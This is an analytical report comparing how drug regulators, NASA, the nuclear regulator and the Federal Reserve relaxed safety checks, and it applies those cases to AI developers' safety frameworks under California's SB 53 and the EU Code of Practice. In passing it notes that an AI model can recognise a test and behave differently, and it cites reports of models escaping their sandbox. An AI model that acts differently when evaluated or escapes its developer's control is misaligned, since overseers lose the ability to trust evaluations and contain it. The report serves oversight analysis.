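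In 12 of the later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If they had been free to make that outcome the primary one, roughly half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. The Physicians' Health Study may be an example of such a switch from the earlier period. Kaplan and Irvin list it as a success with heart attacks as its primary outcome, but according to Evans, the researchers had originally chosen total deaths as the primary outcome.

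However, registration started for all of these trials at about the same time, so Kaplan and Irvin can't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000, and they say they can't show cause. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

Their tables suggest another explanation. About half of the earlier trials had a physical measurement such as blood pressure or artery width as the primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Lowering someone's blood pressure is generally easier than preventing a death. But this can't explain the whole decline, because successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes.

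The 8% figure may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials from across medicine, and 33 of them (about 28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Registration probably made some false successes harder to publish, but these studies don't show how many.

### Surrogate endpoints

Waiting for patients to die or fall ill can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory value or a scan, instead of the outcome patients care about. ICH warns that many treatments have improved a surrogate and then turned out to harm patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which is in Kaplan and Irvin's list, is a well-known example. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and doctors already had drugs to suppress these heartbeats. In the trial, patients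 who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

ICH looks for three kinds of evidence that a surrogate is reliable:

- There is a plausible biological link between the surrogate and the outcome.
- People with worse surrogate values tend to have worse outcomes.
- In trials, treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

The heart drugs had the first two but failed on the third. ICH also cautions that a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another that treats the same disease in a different way.

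In the early 1990s, the Concorde trial found that starting the HIV drug zidovudine early raised patients' CD4 counts but didn't help them live longer. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, predicted patients' outcomes much more reliably. In trials of several drugs, patients whose viral load fell were less likely to develop AIDS or die, and the FDA came to accept lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval.

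Another success is the leukaemia drug imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) points out that the benefit later appeared in national statistics: US deaths fell dramatically, and Swedish patients' life expectancy returned to normal. Most drugs have smaller effects, so national statistics are unlikely to show whether the surrogate outcomes used to approve them were sound.

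Written tests of dangerous ability in AI are also surrogates. OpenAI's virology questions have a plausible link to the danger, because someone who can solve laboratory problems is better placed to grow a virus. But plausibility is the weakest of ICH's three forms of evidence. A developer who wanted the strongest form would have to show that people do better in a real laboratory when they use models that score higher.

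### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

The FDA can grant ordinary approval based on a validated surrogate, and accelerated approval based on one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Accelerated approval lets patients with serious diseases get a drug earlier, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. The FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails, as 이 (2026) explains in *가속승인* ("Accelerated approval"), a guide for Korean investors.

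This arrangement is sensible as long as the second trial happens, but companies also use surrogates outside it. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades, in which most of the approvals were ordinary ones that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate. Ordinary approval doesn't carry the same duty to confirm the benefit.

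The best-known dispute about accelerated approval is over aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, whose primary endpoint was a score for patients' memory and ability to manage daily life. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. That October, after analysing more data, Biogen announced that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but patients in ENGAGE had not benefited.

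In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. An FDA official told them at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, as a surrogate for effectiveness.

On 7 June 2021, the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid. Three of the advisers resigned in protest. The FDA had changed the deciding outcome after everyone involved had seen the results, from one on which the two trials disagreed to one on which they agreed. By Evans' criteria, this is close to the worst kind of endpoint change.

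The FDA had reasons to approve the drug. Alzheimer's patients had few options, the law allows approval based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, and fewer patients in ENGAGE than in the other trial had received the full high dose for long enough. But the drug also cleared amyloid in ENGAGE without slowing patients' decline, so one of the company's own trials was evidence against amyloid as a surrogate.

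In December 2022, congressional investigators called the approval process "rife with irregularities". They found that the FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after a review of about three weeks. The FDA replied that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data. That month, Congress also gave the FDA power to require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval.

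Few patients ever took aducanumab. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, had restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody found out whether the drug worked. Biogen said its reasons had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

A larger trial of lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, has since found modestly slower decline, and the FDA gave that drug full approval in 2023. The trial's result makes the FDA's reliance on amyloid as a surrogate look more reasonable than it did in 2021, but it doesn't show that aducanumab helped anyone or justify the way the agency changed the basis for its decision.

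### The FDA's move to a single trial

The FDA traditionally expected two trials before approving a drug. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, then the agency's head of biologics and its commissioner, announced that it would by default require one main trial with confirmatory evidence for all drugs. The law had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA already approved most cancer drugs that way.

They accept that a second trial cuts the chance of approving a useless drug from 250 in 10,000 to about 6. But they argue that this matters less now that scientists understand how drugs work and can check their effects on the body. They add that a second trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and that even four trials can give misleading results if the researchers choose the endpoints badly or plan the analysis after seeing the results. The last point is right, as the earlier table shows, but it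 supports strict rules about endpoints and doesn't make a second good trial less useful.

The FDA followed up in June with draft guidance, part of a package it described in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), confirmatory evidence can come from related trials, similar drugs, the biology of the disease or records of untreated patients, but it must be strong enough to replace the missing trial. In the draft, the FDA also prefers outcomes that patients care about, with surrogates as an alternative.

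The FDA would also adjust the statistical standard to the drug. It might accept a result that misses the usual 2.5% threshold if there was already good reason to expect the drug to work, and demand a stronger result if there wasn't. To see why, suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in one trial each, and a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. If half of the drugs work, about 400 successes will be true and 13 false. If only 5% work, about 40 will be true and 24 false, so more than a third of the successes will be mistakes.

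This approach is reasonable in principle, but it gives the FDA a lot of discretion, and people who want a drug approved can easily be optimistic about its chances. The draft reduces this danger by asking companies to agree on the approach with the FDA early and write it into the protocol. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports concern about how the agency will decide when two trials are still necessary. It also says that even one large trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of drugs for common conditions such as diabetes. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials had separate concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

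The FDA has made separate changes for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for a conventional trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from February on treatments tailored to individual patients. In October the agency announced a new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs, and one analyst thought the plan might make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

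The single-trial policy resembles legitimate scoping in some ways. The FDA announced it publicly, its reasons don't depend on any one drug's results, and the agency asks for other evidence in place of the second trial. It is much less certain that this evidence gives equal protection, as aducanumab shows. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, it would have had one trial with a positive result on its primary endpoint, a plausible mechanism and scans showing that the drug cleared amyloid. The FDA could still have objected that the trial had stopped early. But the clearest warning that the drug might not work came from ENGAGE, the kind of second trial that a company would no longer have to run by default.

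## Reclassified hazards in spaceflight, nuclear power and banking

A space programme, nuclear plant or bank is usually already operating, and officials decide which findings can interrupt it. An AI developer's position is closer to this than to that of a company waiting for approval to sell a drug.

### The O-ring constraint before Challenger

The space shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas inside. The primary ring was supposed to seal the joint, and the secondary ring was its backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. It did, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced how both organizations responded.

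By December 1982, tests had convinced managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, that the secondary O-ring in the booster joint might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA required such systems to be able to survive one failure, but headquarters waived this requirement for the joint in March 1983, days before the next launch. Two officials told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this.

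In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, almost twice the maximum Thiokol's analysis had allowed for. The secondary ring had held, but it had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, a constraint held up launches until somebody had fixed the problem or had good grounds to conclude that it wouldn't happen on the next flight.

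Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the commission that the constraint required him to present the latest data and check that the damage was still within NASA's experience. Inspectors found heat damage, erosion or escaped gas on the boosters' O-rings after five of those six flights.

He had a technical argument. Engineers believed that putty in the joint had hidden the faulty ring during a low-pressure leak check, and that doubling the pressure would expose any similar fault. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which was meant to protect the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights after leak checks at the lowest pressure and on 88% after checks at the highest.

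Marshall had asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time, and Thiokol proposed closing this one while its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked the Thiokol manager who drafted the request why he did it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, so the final reviews for Challenger listed no open constraint. The shuttle broke up on 28 January, killing all seven crew members. NASA's rules had required Marshall to report the constraint to more senior managers, who apparently never knew about it.

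If Mulloy had enforced the constraint, Challenger would not have flown that day. But the constraint covered the nozzle joint, and the joint that failed was between two segments of the right booster. NASA could have repaired the nozzle joint, lifted the constraint and launched with the fatal fault still in place. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that NASA had used the same kind of analysis for both joints. She argued that once the analysis had failed for one joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other.

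NASA also had evidence about the cold. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened, but one at 50°F hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. The commission estimated that Challenger's joints were at 31°F. On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. If they had included the flights with no ring damage, they would have found problems on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

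### Foam loss before Columbia

Insulating foam covered the space shuttle's external fuel tank. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the orbiter's protective tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Foam came off on most flights anyway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem, and calls this an example of the normalization of deviance.

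When NASA managers labeled a problem an "In-Flight Anomaly", a specific part of the agency was required to resolve it, or prove that it didn't threaten the shuttle or crew, before the next launch.

On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about 12 inches long broke away from a ramp near the front of the tank and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as the agency had done with every earlier loss it had noticed from that ramp. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, after the next launch, which was due on 10 November. The deadline was later moved until after Columbia's flight in January, so NASA flew two missions before the project's response was due.

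This was much like turning a blocking evaluation into a reported one. Managers did discuss the foam before the November mission. At the briefing, they heard that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the ramp's design hadn't changed, although it had. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp wouldn't lose foam again. It got that figure by counting a second ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, and leaving out three earlier losses from the first. The Board found losses on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, there was about a 19% chance of at least one more loss over the next two flights.

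The weaker label also affected later reviews. Managers had to review open anomalies before a launch but not open actions, so the documents for Columbia's review didn't mention the October foam loss. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's wing during launch. The orbiter broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

A more serious classification might not have saved Columbia's crew, because NASA had flown with unresolved foam anomalies before. It first did so in 1992, and after a 1997 flight it flew nine more missions while working on another anomaly. It had closed others by calling the damage an "accepted risk". The Board still considered the classification decision important, because a more serious one might have kept Columbia on the ground or made managers more worried when they learned about the foam strike.

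The schedule probably influenced the decision. NASA wanted to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and a long delay to the November mission would have kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. Some senior managers denied undue pressure, but the Board found the workforce's account more convincing. It also quoted Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, who had written that under a tight schedule, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered".

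### Moving nuclear equipment to lighter requirements

NASA's managers made exceptions shortly before launches, when they already had a bad result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead wrote a general procedure for relaxing requirements. It introduced the rule, known as 10 CFR 50.69, in the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2004). Safety-related equipment at a nuclear plant normally gets "special treatment", which means extra requirements that give more assurance it will work. The rule lets an operator also ask how much each piece of equipment matters to safety:

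| | Significant for safety | Low significance for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | Class 1: keeps its special treatment | Class 3: lighter requirements |
| **Not safety-related** | Class 2: operator must check that its treatment is good enough | Class 4: lighter requirements |

If an operator moves a valve from Class 1 to Class 3, it no longer has to apply the nuclear quality assurance programme to the valve and is exempt from some of the standard rules on testing and reporting. A gap in the valve's quality paperwork therefore matters much less. But the operator must still have "reasonable confidence" that the valve would work in an accident or earthquake. It must also test the valve periodically and correct any fault that would stop it from working.

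The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, sets out how to get there:

1. The operator builds a risk model, which estimates how often different combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. Other experts review it against a standard that the NRC endorses.
2. The NRC examines the operator's proposed method and approves it by amending the plant's licence.
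3. A panel with expertise in risk modelling, safety analysis, plant operation and engineering classifies the equipment. It has to consider dangers that the model leaves out.
4. The operator shows that any increase in the risk of core damage, or of a large early release of radiation, would be small. Safety margins and backup protections must remain.
5. The operator records its reasons before it drops any requirement. It then monitors the equipment, reviews the classifications at least once every two refuelling outages, and changes them if necessary.

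Some of the details guard against abuse. An operator has to classify whole systems, so it can't pick out only the parts whose requirements are inconvenient. The process can also add work, because it may show that equipment outside the old safety category is important. The limit on added risk, which had no counterpart in NASA's waiver process, covers the combined effect of the changes, making it harder for many small relaxations to add up unnoticed.

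The EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025) describes a further check in industry guidance. The operator triples the assumed failure rates of the equipment it wants to downgrade and checks whether the plant's risk is still acceptable. This protects against the possibility that the lighter requirements make the equipment less reliable.

Structural Integrity Associates' *Delivering the Nuclear Promise* says the rule lets operators move about 75% of safety-related items to Class 3, though the company works with the industry and has an interest in promoting the rule. A figure that high could mean that the old category was far too broad, or that the risk models miss some of the reasons engineers put equipment in it.

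The method used to classify a part can determine whether it counts as important. EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, recently asked the NRC to approve a new way to classify pipes and similar parts. Under methods the NRC had already approved, a part was important if its failure would create more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, however unlikely the failure was. EPRI's method would also consider how often the part was likely to fail. NRC staff objected that a pipe expected to break once in 100 million years could then be classified as low importance even if a break was certain to damage the core, and called the change "insufficiently justified".

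The regulator had the power to refuse EPRI's proposal and made EPRI tighten it. EPRI dropped two of the disputed criteria and added a rule that a part is important if its failure would create more than a 1 in 100 chance of core damage. This rule would classify the pipe in the staff's example as important, but the limit is still 100 times looser than the older one. EPRI argues that a severe consequence isn't the same as a high risk, and that a plant with a reliable way to recover from a rare failure is adequately protected. That is reasonable if EPRI's estimates of very rare failures are good.

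### How well the nuclear rule works

There is more evidence about the procedure than about its results. Since January 2022, NRC inspectors have had instructions for checking that plants follow the method the agency approved (NRC's *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2021)). EPRI says its search for dangerous pipes has led plants to change hardware, improve procedures and add inspections. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show whether downgraded equipment is as reliable as it was.

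Accident records can't settle the question either. If the rule caused one extra case of core damage per million years of reactor operation, the expected wait for one extra accident across the roughly 94 reactors in the United States would be more than 10,000 years. The rule requires operators to look for earlier signs, such as valves that fail tests more often than the model assumed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, argues that plants justify many safety cutbacks with deficient risk assessments. Its example is the 2001 decision to let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio continue operating. A few months later, workers found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. This was before 10 CFR 50.69, so it isn't evidence that the rule failed. But the rule relies on the same kind of risk assessment, and peer reviewers can overlook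 the same danger as the people who built the model.

On balance, 10 CFR 50.69 is a strong candidate for legitimate scoping. The reasons for the rule don't depend on anyone wanting a particular failed part to pass, the downgraded equipment keeps some protection, and the operator can't approve its own method.

In 2026 the NRC proposed going further, with a wide revision of its rules under an executive order from President Trump. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use risk calculations to show that a change to a plant adds no more than minimal danger. They could also change some methods of analysis without the NRC's prior review if they had an acceptable programme for validating them. The agency expects its proposals to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said they would remove "unnecessary conservatism"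 (NRC).

In November the NRC also announced that it would focus its independent reactor safety committee on novel and safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports this, and that one aim is to meet the order's licensing deadlines. Each change may be sensible on its own, but together they would make plants depend more on their own models while reducing some of the outside review of that work. Outside review is the part of 10 CFR 50.69 that does the most to make the rule trustworthy.

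The NRC at least published its proposal and asked for comments. The Department of Energy is authorising a separate group of experimental reactors. *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the department secretly rewrote its safety and security directives in 2025, replacing hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards. Outsiders had no chance to object before the department started using the new standards.

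### Stress tests and ratings at the Federal Reserve

In banking, the regulator itself gave up some of its power to block banks' capital plans. The Federal Reserve runs stress tests to check whether large banks would have enough capital, the funding that absorbs losses, to survive a severe recession. The Fed could once reject a bank's plan either because of its test results or because the bank measured its risks or planned its capital poorly. If it did, the bank needed the Fed's permission to pay dividends or buy back shares. In 2014, Citigroup had enough capital to pass the stress test, but the Fed rejected its plan because of weaknesses in its planning.

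In March 2019, the Fed ended the qualitative objection for most banks. It explained that the largest banks had improved their planning, and said its examiners would keep assessing it through ordinary supervision. Banks newer to the process had to go through four annual reviews and pass the last one before they were exempt.

Requiring a record of good results before retiring a blocking test is fair. However, the banks earned that record while the Fed could still stop their payouts, so it doesn't show that they would plan as carefully once the Fed lost that power. Ordinary supervision can identify the same weaknesses, but banks may take private criticism less seriously than a public rejection that angers their shareholders.

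The Fed kept its numerical test, and in 2020 it began using the results to set how much extra capital each bank must hold. A bank that falls short faces automatic limits on payouts. When the pandemic began, the Fed temporarily stopped large banks from buying back shares and capped their dividends. So it could still protect their capital in an emergency, although it had lost a tool for making an individual bank fix poor planning.

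The 2025 change concerned a different restriction, the limits on acquisitions and new activities that large bank holding companies face if they aren't "well managed". The Fed rates these companies on capital, liquidity (their ability to meet payments as they fall due), and governance and controls. Previously, a company lost its well-managed status if it had one "Deficient-1" rating, the less serious of the two failing grades. Under the new rule, a company with one Deficient-1 keeps the status if its other two ratings are satisfactory. A company with even one "Deficient-2" still loses it.

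The Fed argued that the old rule was misleading, because many companies had sound finances but failed on one component. Governor Michael Barr, who had previously led the Fed's bank supervision, dissented because he thought the change would weaken oversight. Poor governance can be an early warning of financial trouble. In August 2022, supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's parent company Deficient-1 for governance and controls but passed it on capital and liquidity. The bank collapsed in March 2023. Under the 2025 rule, the parent company would have counted as well managed with those ratings.

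The old rule didn't save Silicon Valley Bank, since a limit on acquisitions does little to stop depositors from withdrawing their money. But the case suggests that a single failing grade can matter even when the other two look fine. The 2025 change is also harder to defend as scoping than the 2019 change, because the Fed dropped the qualitative objection in 2019 because banks were doing well on it, but relaxed the management standard in 2025 partly because so many were failing it.

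### Who decided, and what protection remained

| Change | Who decided | What they knew | What protection remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring waivers, 1985–86 | The manager who had imposed the constraint | A primary ring had failed and its backup had eroded | A stricter leak check, which also made damage more common |
| Foam "action", 2002 | Shuttle programme managers | Foam had come off the same ramp several times | No changes to the tank before the next two flights |
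| 10 CFR 50.69, from 2004 | A panel at the plant, using a method the NRC had approved | Estimates from a peer-reviewed risk model | Testing, repairs and monitoring |
| Stress tests, 2019 | The Federal Reserve's board | Banks' planning had improved | The numerical test and ordinary supervision |
| "Well managed" status, 2025 | The Federal Reserve's board | Many companies were failing one component | Ordinary supervision, and limits for worse ratings |

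The NASA decisions look worst on all three counts. People who needed to launch on time decided whether a known fault should stop a launch, and they didn't replace the protection they removed. Under the nuclear rule, the operator saves money from a lower classification, but a separate regulator approves the method. The Fed doesn't profit when a bank expands, but no outside body approved its changes, and new governors can reverse their predecessors' judgements.

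### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers have much less evidence about failures. NASA recovered most of its boosters and could measure O-ring damage in thousandths of an inch. Nuclear operators have decades of records on pipes and pumps, and the Fed can study past bank failures. No AI model is known to have caused harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework calls severe. Developers can learn from smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but there are too few to calculate a reliable accident rate.

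The records that do exist also go out of date faster. A replacement pump of the same design will probably fail about as often as the old one, but a new AI model may have new abilities. A nuclear operator claiming that a change adds only a "small" risk under 10 CFR 50.69 can partly measure the numbers behind that claim, while an AI developer claiming the same about a dropped test would be guessing. Unlike an O-ring or a valve, an AI model can also recognise a test and behave differently, and attackers may look for new ways to misuse it.

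The ability to withdraw a model after release may also justify looser rules for some AI releases. NASA couldn't call a shuttle back in the first minutes of a launch, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it within hours. This doesn't help if the harm happens quickly, or if the developer has published the model's weights.

The biggest institutional difference is that a nuclear operator needs the NRC's approval before it can use 10 CFR 50.69, while an AI developer can generally rewrite its own safety framework without outside approval. In this respect, developers are more like NASA, which ran the shuttle and also decided whether it was safe to fly. NASA's internal checks were also weak. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the crucial teleconference the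 night before the launch.

But NASA was a public agency, and after each accident, investigators obtained its internal documents and questioned its managers. The public learned through these investigations that Mulloy had waived his own constraint and that managers had given the foam a weaker label. If an AI company made a similar exception privately and no disaster followed, outsiders might never find out.

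## What the law requires when a company changes its safety framework

AI developers rarely need approval to rewrite their safety frameworks, but some places now require them to disclose the changes. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and explain any important changes.

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. In its opening findings, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) says that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some were not reporting enough to protect the public. Lawmakers therefore made the frameworks compulsory.

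### How a voluntary framework becomes binding

SB 53's framework rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards when a model reaches them, and reviews both before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company.

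The law lets a developer choose the thresholds and safeguards in its safety framework, and the state can then hold the developer to them. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for a developer's disclosures.

If a company breaks its own framework, only California's attorney general can sue, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. SB 53 also gives no agency the power to block a model's release.

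The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a broken promise about a test score is much easier to prove than a failure to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

### The 30-day rule

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". Deleting a hazard would surely count and correcting a typo wouldn't, but many changes fall in between. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research so that further acceleration had to seem likely rather than just possible. A company could honestly regard such an edit as a clarification.

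The law also sets no standard for the justification, and the company doesn't need any agency to approve it. A company could presumably meet the requirement by writing that it was dropping a safeguard to keep up with its rivals, as long as that was true.

Thirty days is also long enough for a company to release a model before it publishes the change. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. SB 53 wasn't law yet, but a company that made the same change under it could wait until three weeks after the release to publish the change. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it had taken to follow its framework by the release date, and a careful reader might notice from this that something had changed.

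### What California would catch and what it would miss

**Removing a hazard.** This would normally be a material modification, so the company would have to announce and explain it. Whether it could remove the hazard at all depends partly on what counts as a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

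- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

A developer could leave mass persuasion out of its framework because it isn't on the list. If the developer removed nuclear weapons, which are on the list, the attorney general could argue that its framework no longer did what the law requires. The developer could reply that it only has to describe its approach to thresholds, and that its approach is to have none for nuclear weapons. The law's text doesn't clearly settle which of them would be right.

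SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from weakening a consequence in its framework, such as by replacing a promise to pause with a promise to publish a report, but the company has to publish the new text and give its reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

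SB 53 often wouldn't require a developer to disclose that it had retired a test, because a developer can drop a test that its framework doesn't name without modifying the framework. OpenAI did this when it replaced two of its tests for Critical biology. The law requires a developer to summarise the assessments it ran on each new model, but not to list the ones it stopped running.

Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could compare successive summaries and ask about a missing test, but the public couldn't, because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

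When a company reads a trigger narrowly, the text of its framework doesn't change, so the 30-day rule doesn't apply. The company still has a duty to comply with the framework, and the Midas Project relied on that duty when it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. If the attorney general took up such a complaint, a judge could decide what the disputed words meant. No outsider could bring about such a ruling when frameworks were voluntary.

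SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about a company's compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception would probably protect a company that sincerely chose the lenient reading of an ambiguous rule and said it had complied. But it covers only statements, so the company could still face a penalty for breaking the framework itself.

Staff may be the most likely to expose a narrow reading, because they may know how their managers explained away a result, which outsiders rarely know. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the law and report it to the attorney general. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors and officers every quarter.

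### What the European Code adds

The European Union is stricter about which hazards a company must consider. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its voluntary Code of Practice sets out a way to do so. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI says it has signed the Code and asks California to treat signatories as compliant with state requirements. SB 53 allows such a substitution only for incident reporting, and only where a federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

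METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for companies that want to follow the Code. Its imaginary developer always assesses four hazards: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each hazard, the developer defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its models haven't reached. It then goes ahead with development, release or use only if it decides the risk is acceptable.

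A signatory that stopped assessing the risks of manipulation or nuclear weapons would therefore have trouble showing that it still followed the Code, even if it announced the change openly.

The Code gives less protection against the other changes, because companies write their own tiers. METR's example of a tier for cyberattacks is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company in the example must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. METR notes that the Code prescribes neither the tier nor the safeguards, so a signatory could raise the threshold from eight hours to sixteen.

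The requirement to judge the overall risk makes a narrow reading less useful, though. Suppose a model takes slightly too long on METR's hacking challenges and stays below the tier. The company must still conclude that the risk from cyberattacks is acceptable, and it can't do so just because the model missed the trigger. It must also reach that conclusion if it retires a test or relaxes a safeguard. But the company makes this judgement itself, using criteria it wrote, which weakens the requirement.

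The EU's AI Office can check the company's work. Signatories reassess their frameworks at least once a year, log changes, and must give the AI Office any updated version within five business days of confirming it. Under the AI Act, fines for developers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large company would find that much harder to ignore than California's $1 million fine.

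| Change | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | Usually allowed if the company publishes and justifies it | Conflicts with the Code for four hazards |
| Test retired | Often missed, unless the framework names the test | Allowed if the company can still assess the risk properly |
| Trigger read narrowly | The attorney general can sue if the reading breaks the framework | The company must still judge the overall risk acceptable |
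| Consequence weakened | Allowed if the company publishes and justifies it | Allowed if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |

### New York and the unfinished rules

When California passed SB 53, New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's approach. A law built on the same model will probably have the same gaps, because companies can revise the frameworks they write.

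*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the technical expertise, and the state checks their claims. The report defends this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to detailed rules that might soon be out of date.

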